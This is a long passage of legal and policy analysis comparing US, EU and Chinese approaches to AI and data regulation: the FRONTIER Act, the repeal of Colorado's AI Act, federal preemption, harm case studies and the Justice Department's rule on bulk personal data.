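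The bill corrects two weaknesses in the state definitions. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model must not help create, and it replaces the test of whether the help was "expert-level" with a test of whether it was publicly available. The bill would therefore probably cover a person who used a model's advice to build software that blacked out a country. Theft of a model's weights would also count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

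Licensed verifiers would be private firms that prove their independence from the AI industry. A verifier would see unredacted records, judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, and send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would address any failings, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved unsafe models, which would give verifiers a reason to be strict that Illinois's auditors lack.

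The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model can pass even if its developer skips precautions worth more than they cost. Suppose the imaginary developer's model, with its expected loss of $100 million a year, also brings society $2 billion a year in benefits. It passes without the $20 million precaution, even though the precaution is worth five times its cost. Kolt would also object that the test relies on estimating probabilities that nobody knows. The federal minimum requirements might demand such precautions anyway, but the Under Secretary would first have to write those requirements.

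The new bill also leaves partly unclear what would happen to a developer that rejected a verifier's advice, a problem Bullock raised about the earlier draft. It would fine very large developers up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports. It sets no specific fine for refusing to make the recommended changes, though the Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. A developer that broke a promise in its own framework would face the same daily fine, so dropping the $20 million precaution would stop saving it money after 20 days.

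People harmed in a disaster could not normally sue the verifier that had approved the model. The bill makes an exception for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection from lawsuits, verifiers might refuse the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But with it, how careful they are would depend almost entirely on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

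### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional or final order suspending or restricting a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgment and lapses after at most 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order needs written findings and lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it by making new findings.

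If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If the developer requests one on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on 15 April, and that final order would expire by 14 July unless renewed.

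The developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company that the Secretary had wrongly shut down could therefore wait more than six weeks for a judge, who could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for ending it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison.

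These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other measure taken on that ground. The clause looks like a response to the events of June, but whether it would have stopped the Commerce Department's order depends on the reason the government gave. An administration that wanted to use export controls could say it was protecting trade secrets or military advantage.

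The scope of the Secretary's power, and of the ban on using other laws, also depends on what counts as an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending." A catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of harm, so a "present" risk might be any material chance that exists today, however distant the disaster. That reading would make both the power and the ban very broad. If courts instead required the disaster itself to be near, both would be narrower, and the government could again use export controls against slower-developing dangers.

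An emergency order would have been easier to target than the June order, because the Secretary could restrict particular uses of a model, such as writing attack software, and leave the rest available. But the bill gives the final decision to the head of a department whose main job is to promote American business, a conflict of interest like the one that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but need not agree. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns.

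### The price of passing a narrow law

A narrow law has advantages. A company can usually tell from its computing and its accounts whether these laws cover it, while Chinese companies must wait for officials to decide whether they hold important data. Few companies have to comply. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, on the bill's focus on a "handful of companies". Supervising so few companies costs little, and legislators from both parties can support rules that most businesses won't notice.

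Those advantages have not always been enough. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Republican-controlled Utah, proposed a frontier AI law. The bill died in the state Senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

The states that succeeded in passing frontier-risk laws impose lighter duties than the EU does through its combined law. The EU's rules apply from a tenth of the computing power that the state laws set as their threshold, and they require developers to evaluate their models and reduce the systemic risks they find. The largest EU fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, while a $1 million fine under the state laws is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company they class as a large developer. So far, separating catastrophic risk from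 individual harms has not given Americans stricter protection against catastrophic risk. American politics may explain this better than the structure of the laws, since the White House has opposed state regulation of both kinds of harm.

The FRONTIER Act would narrow the gap, but its prospects are poor. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no progress between the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July and early September. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The current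 Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act if it has not passed by then.

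## What became of rights protection in the United States

While other states were writing laws on catastrophic risk, Colorado wrote one on individual harm. Lawyers often describe its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as the first comprehensive state AI law, but it dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems and did not cover weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The legislature postponed the act, a federal court froze its enforcement, and the state repealed it in May 2026 before any company had to comply. This outcome is evidence against the view that separate laws protect individuals better.

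### Colorado's 2024 act

The act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required developers and "deployers", the organisations that use such systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. That would have made employers look for bias in their software even if nobody complained. People who received an unfavourable decision could ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal.

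According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis warned when he signed the Colorado AI Act that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he soon formed a working group to revise it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

The second delay came from a lawsuit. Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block the act, and the Justice Department sued as well. Colorado's attorney general agreed with xAI to delay enforcement, and the court made their agreement an order. Under the order, the attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling. The injunction would temporarily block the act while the case continues.

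Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, after both houses had passed it by large majorities. No court had yet ruled on either suit. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the court's order covers it too. xAI had until 11 June to renew its request. If a renewed request is still undecided in January, companies will temporarily be able to ignore the new law without risking a state penalty.

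### What individuals lost and kept

| | 2024 act (repealed) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | Existing anti-discrimination law only |
| Checks before harm occurs | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment | None |
| Notice that software is involved | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
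| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation |

According to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026), the main change in Colorado was to remove "algorithmic discrimination" as a legal concept, along with the duties attached to it. Discrimination is still illegal, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the state's older anti-discrimination laws apply to decisions that software influences, so a rejected applicant can still sue. The legislature therefore kept liability for this harm but dropped most of the requirements meant to prevent it.

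The surviving rights are better than their critics sometimes imply. The person who reviews a decision must have the training and authority to overturn it, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply defer to the software. The law covers people in other states who apply for jobs in Colorado, and people who receive worse terms as well as those who are refused outright. It also reaches further than California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, because it applies where software "materially influences" the outcome rather than where software substantially replaces human judgment. A recruiter who chooses from a ranked list is therefore much more likely to fall under Colorado's law.

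These rights still do little about a bias that no single applicant can see. Suppose hiring software lowers a 58-year-old applicant's score because of an early graduation year. The employer explains that the software ranked the applicant low on "recent qualifications". The graduation year is accurate, so the applicant has no error to correct, and the law does not require anyone to correct a score or prediction. A human reviewer may put this applicant back on the shortlist, but the software will keep marking down everyone else of the same age. The repealed assessments were the part of the law most likely to find this bias.

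The new law also requires courts to divide liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to fault. In the earlier example of a biased hiring tool, the supplier spent $20 million on a fix because it expected to pay $30 million in claims. If courts assigned half the fault to the employers, the supplier would expect to pay only $15 million and would save money by leaving the bias in place. The employers would owe the other $15 million, and the law voids contract terms that would shift their share back to the supplier. The employers could demand a better tool, but if 1,000 of them split that $15 million equally, each would owe only $15,000, which may be less than the cost of finding out what was wrong.

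The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". For applicants the loss is partly theoretical because the old requirements never took effect, but they would have on 30 June 2026 if the court and the legislature had not intervened.

### Why the frontier laws passed

The governors of California and New York signed frontier AI laws in the eight months before Colorado's repeal, and the governor of Illinois signed one less than eight weeks after it. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all four states, so party control does not explain why Colorado repealed its law while the other three enacted theirs.

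Cost is a better explanation, mainly because of who had to pay. Every sizeable employer, bank, landlord, insurer and hospital in Colorado that used AI for important decisions would have needed a risk programme and yearly assessments. The frontier laws place their heaviest duties on a few very large companies, which already employ safety staff and can publish a plan at very little cost. Legislators who defended Colorado's act heard objections from employers in their own districts, whereas the objections to frontier laws came from a few technology companies, most of them based elsewhere.

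Catastrophic risk involves a small number of companies, but supporters of separation cannot limit rights protection to so few. Any serious law on hiring must bind many employers. Lawmakers could ease the burden on employers by placing more of the duties on software suppliers, since one supplier may serve thousands of employers. But SB 26-189 mainly requires suppliers to give their customers documentation, such as a tool's known limits and the kinds of data used to train it.

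Industry groups opposed many kinds of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the campaign of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose economist estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. In May 2026 the CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, but he signed it. This suggests that broad AI laws can survive too.

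Federal pressure was strong but came too late to explain everything that happened to rights protection. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order singled out Colorado's act, on the ground that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. But Polis had asked for changes in 2024, and the legislature had postponed the act four months before the order. New York and Illinois passed frontier laws after the order. Federal pressure also extended to frontier legislation, as a White House letter helped to defeat Utah's bill.

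The two kinds of law also lost similar duties. In California and New York, as in Colorado, governors and legislators mostly cut duties requiring companies to check or change their systems, and usually kept disclosure requirements. Illinois, which kept audits, is the exception. American lawmakers seem to have found prior control hard to pass for either kind of harm, but easier where only a few companies had to pay for it.

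Separation did not prevent the repeal of Colorado's law, though it probably did not cause it either. The EU's high-risk rules, which cover hiring as part of a combined law, have so far helped job applicants no more than Colorado's law did, but they are still due to apply in December 2027 with their testing duties largely intact. This is only weak evidence in favour of a combined law, because repealing an EU rule requires the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments, while Colorado needed only one legislative session.

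### Preemption as a test of the dividing line

A federal law that preempts state rules on one kind of harm must define that harm precisely enough for judges to leave state rules on other harms in place. Preemption clauses are therefore a practical test of whether lawmakers can separate individual harms from state security harms.

The first major federal proposal to limit state AI laws did not separate individual harms from security harms. In 2025 Republicans in Congress attached a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill, and later offered to shorten it to five years. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, including Colorado's act and any frontier law. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

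The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, was narrower. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted laws of general application and laws on what happens after a model is deployed. It defined development as a developer's work before deployment, including training a model, adjusting it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

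That wording divides state laws by the stage of a product's life, whereas the distinction between individual and state security harms depends on who is harmed. The two divisions do not match, because developers often have to prevent individual harms during training. A state that required a company to test its hiring model for age bias before selling it would be protecting individual applicants by regulating development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that many state laws mix duties for developers and deployers, or require pre-release documents about systems that employers will use later.

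The draft's supporters and reporters described its effect differently. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* quotes a document in which Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". It said a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another on watermarks, would be preempted. The draft itself did not distinguish between "federalized" and "preempted". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, said the draft would not override laws such as Illinois's.

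Bullock expected courts to read the clause broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but judges have usually looked at what a state law does in practice. *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) concerned California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court found that the sales ban was in effect such a rule. By the same reasoning, a state rule on selling or offering AI would be preempted if a company could realistically obey it only by changing how it trained its model.

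On that reading, Bullock thought, the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's SB 26-189 and some of California's rules on automated decisions. It would also have displaced a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It was less clear whether the draft would have displaced laws on children's chatbots, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, because they regulate companies that offer chatbots but may require a company to retrain its model. A bill mainly about catastrophic risk could thus have removed several protections against individual harms without offering similar ones.

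Bullock's remedy was one-to-one preemption, under which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk would displace only state rules on the same subjects. Bullock believed that most AI safety advocates, and some child safety groups, would drop their opposition if the sponsors clearly limited the bill this way. The limit also makes political sense, because a bill without child safety provisions will attract powerful opponents if it threatens state child safety laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed a similar principle, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

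### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors moved most of the way towards one-to-one preemption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting". Four kinds of state law would survive:

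- laws that apply generally, such as those on fraud or discrimination;
- rules on how deployers and users employ AI;
- laws protecting minors;
- rules on the state's own purchase and use of AI.

This clause separates the harms much better than the June draft because it names the harm and the types of duty instead of a stage of production. Colorado's rules on what an employer must tell an applicant concern the use of AI, so they should be safe. The four exceptions less clearly cover Colorado's documentation duties for software suppliers, since those duties apply to developers, but the duties do not concern catastrophic risk.

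Some of the wording is still ambiguous. "Catastrophic-risk" might limit all three listed duties or only the first, transparency. If it limits only transparency, a state could not require the supplier of a hiring tool to commission an independent bias audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the clause as covering "artificial intelligence developers", a wider group than frontier developers, and raises the question of whether the exceptions for privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. The word "new" is also puzzling, because the summary names existing laws as the clause's targets.

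Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also warned in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that poor drafting could extend the clause to patient and consumer safety laws. He objected to the timing too, because state laws would give way immediately while a market of licensed verifiers could take years to develop. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August just to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Section 9 preempts fewer state laws than the June draft did, but it has no end date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years.

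On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill that would use "floor preemption", meaning the federal act would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years (later five) | Senate removed it, July 2025 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Sponsors introduced its frontier rules separately as the FRONTIER Act |
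| FRONTIER Act as introduced | New duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act as revised in November | Only laws less protective than the act | Full text unpublished on 29 November |

A federal floor makes it less important to draw the line correctly. If a court mistook a Colorado rule on hiring tools for a frontier rule, the rule would still stand as long as it protected people more than federal law did. But judges would have to decide what "more protective" means. California gives frontier developers longer to report an incident than the FRONTIER Act would, but it protects whistleblowers better. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might uphold or strike down all of California's law, while one who compared them clause by clause would keep the whistleblower rules and replace the deadline.

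Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. If the standard only set minimum requirements, technology companies would gain much less from it than from a single national rulebook, because each state could still add stricter duties.

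The Trump administration has also tried to displace state laws without Congress. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's 2024 act where the two conflicted. Colorado had by then repealed that act, but the theory could apply to similar laws elsewhere. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and by late November no court had ruled on the question. This route is worse for individuals than the FRONTIER Act, which would at least replace the state frontier laws it displaced with federal duties. The FTC's statement would remove state protections against discrimination without adding federal ones.

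### Child safety in separate bills

The June draft contained no protections for children. A spokesperson for Obernolte said these were meant for separate legislation, and that Obernolte wanted Congress to pass several bills to carry out the White House's plans for AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, preferred a combined approach and put strict safeguards for children into a rival national framework.

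Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, thought the June draft "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws". That fear was reasonable, because the draft might have cancelled state chatbot laws years before Congress passed a substitute. It is less justified for the FRONTIER Act, which expressly keeps state laws protecting minors. The act has no specific exception for job applicants, so they must rely on its more general ones.

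Child safety has advanced further in Congress than any general law on AI discrimination. In late June 2026, the House passed a package of online safety bills by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Children and job applicants are both identifiable victims of individual harms, but protecting children is politically easier because few legislators want to vote against it and the bills regulate online platforms and chatbot companies rather than employers in every district.

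Yet the House package left out a duty of care, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to young users. Colorado's legislators removed the same kind of duty from their law on discrimination. Several senators called the House package "toothless", and by early August a Senate committee had approved four bills, which also cover AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers must agree on one text before the current Congress ends in January, or the bills will have to be reintroduced.

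## Harms that fall on both sides of the line

The drafters of American preemption clauses struggled to separate state laws on individual harms from those on state security harms, and real events can be harder to sort. A single leak or cyberattack may hurt thousands of identifiable people and also weaken a government. A long series of small wrongs may do great public damage without ever meeting the legal definition of a catastrophe.

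### Five cases

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error. One input was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay years of benefits. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the tax office's methods unlawful and discriminatory.

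Commercial data can expose soldiers. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) describes how researchers at Duke University posed as foreign buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 American service members for 12 to 32 cents each. The records included home addresses, health conditions and financial details. In April 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Congress of "multiple threat reports" that adversaries were using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel, according to *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

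Several families have sued AI companies after children who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service offering AI companions. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the lawsuits. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

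In June 2024 criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that tests blood for hospitals in south-east London. Two hospital groups postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Nobody has shown that those attackers used AI, but other criminals have used it since. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some in health care, and to help extort money from them. The case tested here is an attack like the one on Synnovis in which a general-purpose model does much of the technical work under a criminal's direction.

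Two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, a fake recording spread online in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. It appeared during a legal pause in campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost, although nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

### Where four legal tests put them

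| Case | EU: high-risk system | EU: systemic risk | China: important data | US states: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes: decisions on public benefits are a listed use | No: it was not a general-purpose model | Probably not: the losses fell on individual families | No: it was not a frontier model, and the harm came from thousands of separate decisions |
| Bulk data on soldiers | No: a dataset is not an AI system | No: a dataset is not a model | Yes, once officials confirm it: a leak could endanger national security | No: selling data involves no frontier model |
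| Chatbots and minors | Usually not: companionship is not a listed use | Arguable: harm to public health can count, but the code of practice does not make developers assess this danger | No: the harm fell on individuals | No: the deaths were separate, and the definition does not list this conduct |
| Ransomware at a hospital | No: attack software is not a listed use | Yes, if the model is in the top class: developers must assess help with cyberattacks | Possibly: the patients' records may qualify by number | Probably not: a person directed the attack, and it is unlikely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |
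| Faked election recording | Only if the developer meant the tool to influence votes | Possibly: the code covers manipulation, but a small voice-cloning model falls outside the top class | No: the forgery is not data that needs protecting from leaks | No: it caused no mass casualties or property damage |

The American definition covers none of the five cases, and each of the other tests clearly covers only one, sometimes conditionally, mainly because the tests depend on different things. A system is high-risk because of its use, while systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities and catastrophic risk on the size and manner of an incident. Only China's test depends on who would suffer. So although officials can apply these tests, most of them do not separate individual harms from state security harms.

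Other laws may still cover a case that falls outside all four tests. Setzer's and Raine's parents sued under ordinary liability law, and China's rules on AI companions address the same danger. Šimečka and Tódová could each have sued for defamation, although no court could have ruled before the vote.

A "yes" doesn't guarantee protection either. Under the EU's transitional rules, a tax office that already uses a model like the Dutch one might not have to comply with the high-risk duties until August 2030.

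### Small harms without a single incident

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites research that divides existential risks from AI into decisive ones, which strike in one event, and accumulative ones, which build up. The same division applies to smaller harms. Laws written for a decisive event miss the Dutch benefits scandal. By January 2024 the finance ministry had recognised 33,335 people as victims and owed each of them at least €30,000, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Those payments alone came to about €1 billion, which was more than $1 billion at the time. But no single decision cost nearly that much, and a wrongly reclaimed benefit is a different kind of loss from a destroyed power station.

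The scandal also affected the state by bringing down a government. Chin would call this a second-order effect, an unintended consequence of the first harm. Chin's example is mass unemployment that leads to political instability. The resignation was probably not a state security harm, because the institutions worked. Ministers took responsibility and voters chose a new parliament. The loss of trust in the tax office is closer to Smuha's "societal harm".

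Suppose a chatbot has 20 million young users and contributes to one death a year for every million of them. That would make 20 deaths in a year and 60 in three years. The three-year total would pass the 50 deaths in the American definition, but each death would be a separate incident. A legislature could instead count deaths over a period, and this chatbot would then reach the threshold if the period were three years but not if it were one.

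Counting this way would bring in many ordinary products, since cars and painkillers contribute to far more than 50 deaths a year. Somebody would also have to decide which deaths a chatbot had contributed to, and the companies would dispute each one. A running total is a better reason to open an investigation than to suspend a model. The EU Act's incident reports already provide part of what this would need, but a companion chatbot built on a smaller model may fall outside both tiers that require them.

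Accumulated harm is also difficult to repair. Checking tens of thousands of Dutch families individually would have taken years, so officials used a light check and paid everyone who passed it a flat sum. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 people who were not really victims had received compensation (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million. Many real victims with larger losses are still waiting, and the government aims to settle every family's financial losses by the end of 2027, according to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The usual argument for relying on liability for individual harms assumes that courts or officials can later identify who lost what, but after a decade of automated suspicion the Dutch state could do so only slowly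 or inaccurately.

### The American rule on bulk personal data

Bulk data is the one case with a dedicated US rule. President Biden ordered the rule in February 2024, and the Justice Department issued it that December. It took effect on 8 April 2025, and audit and some reporting duties followed in October. The department's National Security Division runs it, and the department's *Data Security* page describes the rule's restrictions as "effectively export controls".

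The rule applies to deals that would give a "country of concern", or people and companies tied to one, access to sensitive personal data about Americans. There are six such countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. A foreign company counts as tied to one of them if, for example, that country owns at least half of it or it has its main office there. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks* sets out how much data makes a deal "bulk":

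| Type of data | Deal is covered above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Three other kinds of biological data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain personal identifiers, such as social security numbers linked to names | 100,000 people |

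A seller must add up its deals over the previous 12 months, so it cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large sale into small ones. If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. A file of identity numbers for 50,000 people would fall below the threshold for that type, but if it also contained those people's health data, the threshold would drop to 10,000 and the rule would cover the file.

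The rule completely bans selling or licensing bulk data to a covered buyer, and giving such a buyer access to bulk genomic or similar biological data. It allows contracts with suppliers and employees, and some investments, if the American company meets federal security requirements such as encryption and access controls. Americans who sell data to buyers in other foreign countries must forbid those buyers by contract from passing it on to a country of concern. Payroll, ordinary banking, telecommunications and much medical research are exempt.

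The thresholds for bulk data do not apply to some data about the government. In a 2024 investigation, the magazine WIRED bought phone location data and found up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base in Germany, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. A sale limited to that base would fall well below the threshold of 1,000 devices. The rule therefore covers any amount of location data from places on an official list, and any amount of sensitive data marketed as concerning current or recent government staff. The word "marketed" leaves a gap. The Duke researchers could pick out people living near the Marine Corps base at Quantico, and if a broker sold such a file as a list of local households without mentioning the military, the ordinary thresholds would apply.

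### Why it is a security rule

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reports that experts did not expect Congress to pass one this year. A bill introduced in April was still in a House committee in August (LegiScan, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). The president could restrict foreign buyers without Congress because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows restrictions on foreign transactions during a declared emergency. That law would not have allowed him to give Americans a general right to control their data at home.

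The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) also argues that a privacy law would have been the wrong tool. It distinguishes privacy protections, which prevent harm to individuals, from security measures, which address "collective risks". Some commenters wanted an exemption for people who consented to the sale of their data, but the department refused because the combined effect of such choices had helped to create the security risk. It compared the exemption to letting a company decide whether to send sensitive technology to a foreign adversary.

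The department rejected arguments based on anonymity for similar reasons. Removing names from location data does not hide when a base changes its guards. Small samples can also reveal a lot about a population. It pointed out that Meta needs a list of only 1,000 customers, with at least 100 from one country, to find a million similar people for advertisers.

These arguments support treating bulk data as a security problem, but they do not rule out a role for privacy law. Licata, who helped run the programme, writes that even perfect individual consent would do little to reduce the danger. That may be true of consent, but privacy laws can also limit what companies collect, and a broker cannot sell location data that no app has gathered. In 2026, Wyden and other members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon asking it to disable the advertising identifiers that let companies track soldiers' phones,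 a measure very similar to a privacy protection.

California's Delete Act, a privacy law meant to help individuals control their data, also supplied some of the best evidence of the danger to national security. It requires data brokers to file yearly disclosures, and in those for 2025, 33 brokers reported selling data to, or sharing it with, "foreign actors", a term limited to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Electronic Privacy Information Center found these reports in the public filings. They revealed a national weakness that federal officials could act on.

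The security rule does much less to protect individuals. It does not cover sales between Americans, so a broker can sell a soldier's health record to an abusive former partner in Ohio unless another law forbids it. Under Chinese law, either patients or the state can block the export of hospital records. The American rule lets the state block a sale, but people cannot approve a banned sale of their own records and often cannot prevent a legal one.

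So far the state has barely used its veto. The Justice Department published guidance in April 2025, but Licata wrote in August 2026 that the programme had "largely remained inert" since then. The department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year, but the administration's 2027 budget request included nothing for it. Licata has an interest in the programme's survival, but the missing budget is on record. Licata also argues that the Justice Department is the right home for the programme because, unlike the Commerce Department, it has no duty to promote American business. That would remove one source of neglect, but the office would still need funding. The rule also rests on an executive order, so any future president could cancel it without Congress.

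### Dividing cases by size

The bulk data rule uses a numerical threshold to decide when a sale of data to China is a security matter as well as a privacy matter. Sales below the threshold are only a privacy matter, if they are regulated at all. Companies can check whether they have crossed the threshold without knowing anything about a foreign government's intentions. The rule also corrects two weaknesses of a simple threshold by adding up deals over a year and removing the threshold for the most sensitive targets.

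Any particular threshold remains hard to defend. China's guide for financial information companies treats biometric data as a security matter once it covers 100,000 people, a hundred times the American figure. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because the American rule restricts only deals with six countries, while China's classification imposes continuing duties wherever the data goes. Measures of catastrophe vary even more. American states set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while Chin defines catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

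A size threshold would not have helped in the other cases. The fake Slovak recording involved two people's voices, so a threshold based on the number of people whose data was misused would have classed it as an individual harm. Its possible effect on a national election did not depend on that number.

### Applying both sets of duties

The ransomware case suits a different solution, in which both regimes apply in full. Patients suffer a personal loss if the hospital postpones their operations or the criminals publish their records. The state loses part of an essential service, and the same attackers may be preparing to hit other hospitals. Treating only one of these harms as real would leave either the patients or the state unprotected. Under EU law, the hospital would normally report to both a data protection authority and a cybersecurity authority, and patients could still claim compensation.

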